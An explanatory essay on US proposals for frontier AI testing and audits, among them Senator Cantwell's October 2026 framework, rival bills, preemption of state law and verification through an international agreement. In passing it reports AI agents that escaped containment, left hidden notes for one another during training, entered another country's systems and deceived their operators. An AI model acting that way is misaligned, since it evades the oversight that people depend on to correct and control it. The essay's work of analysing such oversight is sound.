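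A developer can also offer the model through its own servers first, watch how people misuse it, and decide later whether to publish it. It can leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data, which is harder to undo than a trained refusal, though a determined user could supply the papers again. Or it can publish a smaller version and keep the strongest one closed. After release, hosting sites can remove copies retrained for crime, cloud companies can cut off abusive customers, and firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. DNA screening works whichever model a customer used, and even if they used none.

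American law could require American developers to do some of this, but Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The US government can't make a Chinese developer delay a release, but it could restrict American businesses from using the model. It would probably have a stronger legal basis for that than it had against Anthropic, because the president already has emergency powers over technology imported from foreign adversaries.

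## The rules Cantwell proposes and the rival plans

The government had to improvise its powers over Anthropic and OpenAI in June, and only Congress can give it better ones. Cantwell has promoted AI testing legislation since 2024. Her early bills relied on voluntary standards, but in October 2026 she proposed rules that would keep a frontier model off the market until it passed an independent audit.

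### The earlier bills

As chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, Cantwell assembled and advanced a bipartisan package of AI bills, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. One of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have written the federal testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute, into law. The committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, so she and Young had to start again in February 2026.

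Schlosser (2026) reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’* that by mid-September 2026 Cantwell was complaining that Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said publicly that they feared their own products could threaten human survival.

Her complaint is only partly fair. Her own bill was less than two and a half years old, and it wouldn't have required any company to submit a model for testing. The delay probably hurt the testing center more. If Congress had defined the center's duties in 2024, a commerce secretary would have had less freedom to redirect it, and the center might have had several more years to hire people and develop tests.

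### The framework of 7 October

Cantwell's office set out the framework's six principles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The first is that the federal government should set enforceable safety standards. NIST would write them with other agencies, make them measurable, and update them as the technology changes.

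The standards would have to cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, much as Cantwell had described in July. They would also cover loss of human control, AI that automates its own improvement, and agents that escape from secure test environments. The June order's benchmark, by contrast, measures only hacking. Models would get closer review if they had dangerous abilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls.

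The second principle is continuous testing, review and auditing. No covered model should reach the public until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets the standards. Testing would continue after release, which makes sense because developers keep changing their models and safeguards.

NIST already helps run a similar scheme for encryption. It publishes a standard for products that encrypt sensitive government data, accredited private laboratories test the products at the vendor's expense, and a joint American and Canadian program validates the results. This shows that private laboratories can test products against a federal standard. But vendors have often waited a year or more for validation, and in that time an AI company would have released several more models.

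Under the third principle, developers would publish the risks they find and what they have done about them, report safety incidents to the government, and face penalties for violations. Reportable incidents would include "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal depending on the violation, but that the details would have to wait for a bill.

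Under the fourth principle, government and industry would work together on "defensive AI" that protects against AI-driven attacks, and the federal government would help states and cities protect essential services. This part of the framework comes closest to Ramzanali's argument that critical infrastructure needs hardening whatever happens with testing. The fifth principle concerns children, workers and human oversight of consequential decisions, and has little to do with testing. The sixth calls for common international standards under American leadership.

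The framework proposes specialized standards for what it calls open-source models, to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse and help the United States lead in open models. Neither the framework nor Ramzanali's testimony specifies which goal takes priority when they conflict.

### From federal experts to a mix of testers

In July Cantwell spoke about government experts, and her office demanded that federal agencies lead the testing. In October she proposed a smaller role for them. Government and outside experts would both test models, and a model's release would depend on an independent audit. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) describes it as a third-party audit.

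The aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while an outside tester might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape.

This plan is better than the one in the July press release. It uses federal specialists where secret knowledge gives them an advantage, and it draws on groups like METR, which studied the escaped OpenAI agents in more detail than any federal agency has publicly. It also gives less work to CAISI, which has too few people to test everything.

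But this could weaken the agencies' leading role, because they would write the standards and run some of the tests while a private auditor might decide whether a model had passed. If the developer chose and paid that auditor, the arrangement would recreate part of the conflict of interest that Cantwell had complained about in aviation.

### What the framework leaves open

The framework came without bill text, so its gaps may be temporary, but several are large. It doesn't define a covered model or settle who would license the auditors, who would pay them, or how long an audit could take.

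It also names no official who would enforce the ban on release. Suppose an auditor finds that Heron, the imaginary model from the discussion of the June order, meets the hacking standard but fails the biological one. Under the framework, the company shouldn't release Heron. If the company disagrees and releases it anyway, somebody must have the power to stop the release, and somebody else must be able to hear the company's appeal. NIST would be an awkward enforcer because it isn't a regulator, which is partly why companies share information with it.

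The standards would cover development as well as deployment, but the audit is tied to release, so it would miss models that stay inside a company. It would have missed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. To cover such models, a bill would need a separate trigger, such as the start of a large training run or a model's first use inside the company.

### The letter with Senator Rounds

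Six days later Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Rounds chairs the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. The phrase "tens of thousands of incidents" comes from their letter.

They wanted NIST and CAISSI to develop standards faster, and asked the administration to make sure CAISSI had the money and technical expertise to keep up. They also wanted CAISSI, the Energy Department, the national laboratories and other federal facilities to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks. Qualified outside testers would "complement" the government's work, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, so federal agencies would have the main role, as they did in July.

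The letter's testing proposals are more modest than the framework's because they focus on what agencies can do rather than on what companies must submit to. That may be why a Republican could sign the letter. The administration could also act on it without a new law. Giving the laboratories a clear assignment would fill the largest gap in the June order. Funding would be harder to secure because Congress would have to appropriate most of it.

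### Five rival plans

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. Obernolte accepted federal oversight of frontier developers, and in exchange Trahan accepted limits on state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) analyzes the draft in detail.

The draft would move CAISI out of NIST, give it regulatory powers and authorize $100 million a year for it. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000, so that amount would pay for about 285 people if the center spent nothing on computing. The center would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and write rules on their conflicts of interest. Developers would publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

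Enforcement is the weak part. The center could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. But Bullock finds it unclear whether a developer would have to do anything if the auditor saw everything and concluded that the safeguards against biological misuse were inadequate. He thinks that the center might be able to fix this through its rulemaking power, but that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read such powers broadly.

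The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the closest to what Cantwell's office wanted in July. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part. Developers who deployed a model without taking part would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. As introduced in September 2025, the bill sets no passing score and doesn't clearly state what happens if a company fails.

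OpenAI accepts one of Cantwell's main premises. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which the company published in June, says the government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate," including classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing. The blueprint would require evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, and would tie federal purchases to meeting these requirements.

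The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the necessary test methods, measurements and certified assessors don't exist yet, and that the blueprint gives single sentences to tasks that would take years. The blueprint's most detailed part is the override of state law. If state laws lapsed when the president signed the bill and competent auditors weren't available until three years later, there would be very little oversight in between.

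In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes binding federal standards for each developer's safety framework, with government examiners to check compliance. The standards would draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent expertise. Under the plan in ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the government would do the checking first because no private market for it exists, then hand work over to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. The government would always keep the authority to act if those firms failed.

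Cantwell's framework needs something similar. If it requires an audit before release and no qualified auditors exist, either new models stop coming out or unqualified auditors approve them. ARI's sequence avoids this only if CAISSI grows very quickly, because the government would have the most work at the start, when it has the fewest people.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his plan at the end of November. According to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he warned that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger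 model to help build the next one.

His plan goes further than Cantwell's in one important way, because it would let the government act during training, which is when OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another.

| Plan | Who tests | Mandatory? | Who can block a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's framework, October | Government and outside experts, plus an independent auditor | Yes | A model without a passed audit shouldn't be released, but no official is named to enforce this | Not among the six principles |
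| Great American AI Act, June draft | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Yes | Nobody clearly | Overrides laws on developing models for three years |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | A developer that doesn't take part can't deploy, but there is no passing score | No override |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI and third-party auditors | Yes, for the main evaluations and audits | Main lever is federal purchasing | Overrides state rules |
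| ARI's plan, August | Government examiners, later also approved private firms | Yes | Government keeps authority to act | Narrow override, only with strong federal rules |
| Amodei's proposal, November | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Yes | Government, which could also block training | In 2025 he opposed suspending state laws without a federal standard |

All six plans would require some form of checking, including the two from companies that would be subject to it. They differ much more on who could stop a model and what would happen to state law.

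*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment, based on Hassabis's proposal. OpenAI was also backing a House bill called the FRONTIER Act. That same month, senators were considering a "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty would be quick to write into law because it needs no agreed tests, but without them a company would have trouble knowing in advance whether it had done enough.

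### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is that the leading companies want expensive rules because their smaller competitors can't afford them.

This does happen in other industries, and Anthropic would have obvious reasons to like a rule that slowed its rivals. How much it applies depends on which companies a law covers. Reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on chips that peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second and do useful work 40 percent of the time. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $140 million. A company that can spend this on one training run can afford an audit. A threshold based on measured abilities could cover much smaller companies, which might need public money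 to pay for the tests.

Amodei's waiting period would also apply to Anthropic, and a company in second place could use those months to catch up. His motives could still be self-interested, since a leading company might accept a delay in exchange for rules that keep newcomers out.

Sacks's objection applies more strongly to plans in which companies write the standards or choose their own examiners. Under Cantwell's framework, NIST would write the standards, and companies could influence the agency mostly through public drafts and comments. The administration's August framework looks more open to the objection, because three leading developers commented on a draft that officials kept from the public.

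### One national rule or many

Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute makes a different objection to Cantwell's framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He thinks a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating. Ted Cruz, who chairs Cantwell's committee, also wants a federal standard to deal with the patchwork, though he told reporters he would like a role for "independent judges" of AI safety.

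Bullock describes the frontier safety transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so a company that complies with one already meets most of the requirements of the others. Compliance could become more expensive as more states legislate, because a company might have to run different tests on the same model for different states, with little benefit to anyone.

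Bullock supports replacing these three laws with an equivalent federal system, but he objects to the Great American AI Act because it would override much more. It would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and he expects courts to judge laws by their effect rather than their wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law didn't let states do. By the same reasoning, the Act might override a state rule about chatbots for children if a company could comply only by changing how it trains its models. Bullock therefore considers the draft harmful on balance as written, even though he thought in July that its federal provisions were the best anyone had proposed.

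In September, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. This is safer while the federal system is unproven. Once that system has working standards and enough examiners, the case for a single national rule on testing frontier models becomes much stronger, because fifty states can't each hire specialists such as nuclear weapons designers to do the testing.

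Cantwell has sided with the states in this dispute. In 2025 she helped defeat a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 to 1. Republicans will probably demand some override of state laws in return for their votes, so her bill will need a position on it.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these plans, including the Future of AI Innovation Act. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September, but Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on his own bill in October without Cantwell.

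The Great American AI Act seems to have become the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan were promoting together by September. Trahan has since released a revised version without him, although they are still talking. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count it, but not Cantwell's framework, among three serious frontier bills. The other two appeared at the start of December.

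The first new proposal is Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a license before a company releases an advanced model. The second, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. MONITOR and FRONTIER leave the testing to independent organizations, and FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards.

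All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. SAFE comes closest to the federal lead that Cantwell's office called for in July, and it covers the internal models that her framework might miss. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and a company with a major release every 110 days could put out about five models in that time. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once.

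Those powers are awkward for Democrats. In November Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, promised to investigate a "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce" in a dispute over the chipmaker Nvidia (quoted in Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Yet his party's bills would put a new AI regulator in that department, and SAFE would let the commerce secretary decide which models Americans may use. Because a law has to work even under secretaries its sponsors distrust, there is a good argument for requiring written reasons, setting deadlines and letting a court overrule the secretary.

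All of these bills expire with the present Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again, where she could choose the hearings. She may have competition, as one senator has proposed a select committee on AI and Senate Democrats are debating how to act quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). A select committee could bring together subjects now split among several committees, but members would first have to settle who sits on it.

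Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that must pass every year, as Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes. Congress created Cantwell's AI advisory panel this way, in a defense bill it passed over Trump's veto, although the fight then was about other parts of the bill.

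The administration is imposing part of the Democrats' program itself. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The task force has no statutory power to enforce this, but companies may be reluctant to defy it after what happened to Anthropic in June.

### What an international agreement could check

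Cantwell's last question in July was about arms control. On 23 September, she and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate an AI agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping. They wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, monitoring, human control of autonomous systems, and technological ways to verify that each side was complying. The summit was planned for the next day, so the letter could have had little effect on the agenda.

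A non-proliferation regime tries to keep a dangerous technology from spreading to more countries. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares what countries declare with what its inspectors measure. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. Supplier countries also restrict exports of sensitive equipment.

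The treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium. A few companies make nearly all of them, and training a frontier model takes a great many. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 of the chips described above. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts, which is more than the average draw of 100,000 American homes. Inspectors could find a site like that and count its chips.

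Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training run and check that the results matched what the developer had declared. This might reveal a secret training run at a known site, but not one at a hidden site or spread across many small sites. As methods improve, a dangerous model will also need fewer chips, so a limit that works today will gradually stop working.

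An agreement on testing would raise other difficulties. Each government could test its own companies' models and share the results, using a digital fingerprint of the trained parameters to show that the tested model was the one in use. But a fingerprint can't show that the tests were hard enough, and neither government will want to show the other its best tests of hacking ability. Open-weight models are easier because any country can download and test them, but by then everyone else can download them too.

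The politics look no easier. In a September post, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and said Xi had announced that China would do nothing to impede AI. If each leader thinks the other won't accept limits, a treaty on the scale of the nuclear one is a long way off.

Requiring countries to warn each other would be a more realistic start. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents, when neither would have let the other inspect its missiles. An equivalent agreement for AI would cover agents that escape and enter another country's systems, as OpenAI's did in Australia.
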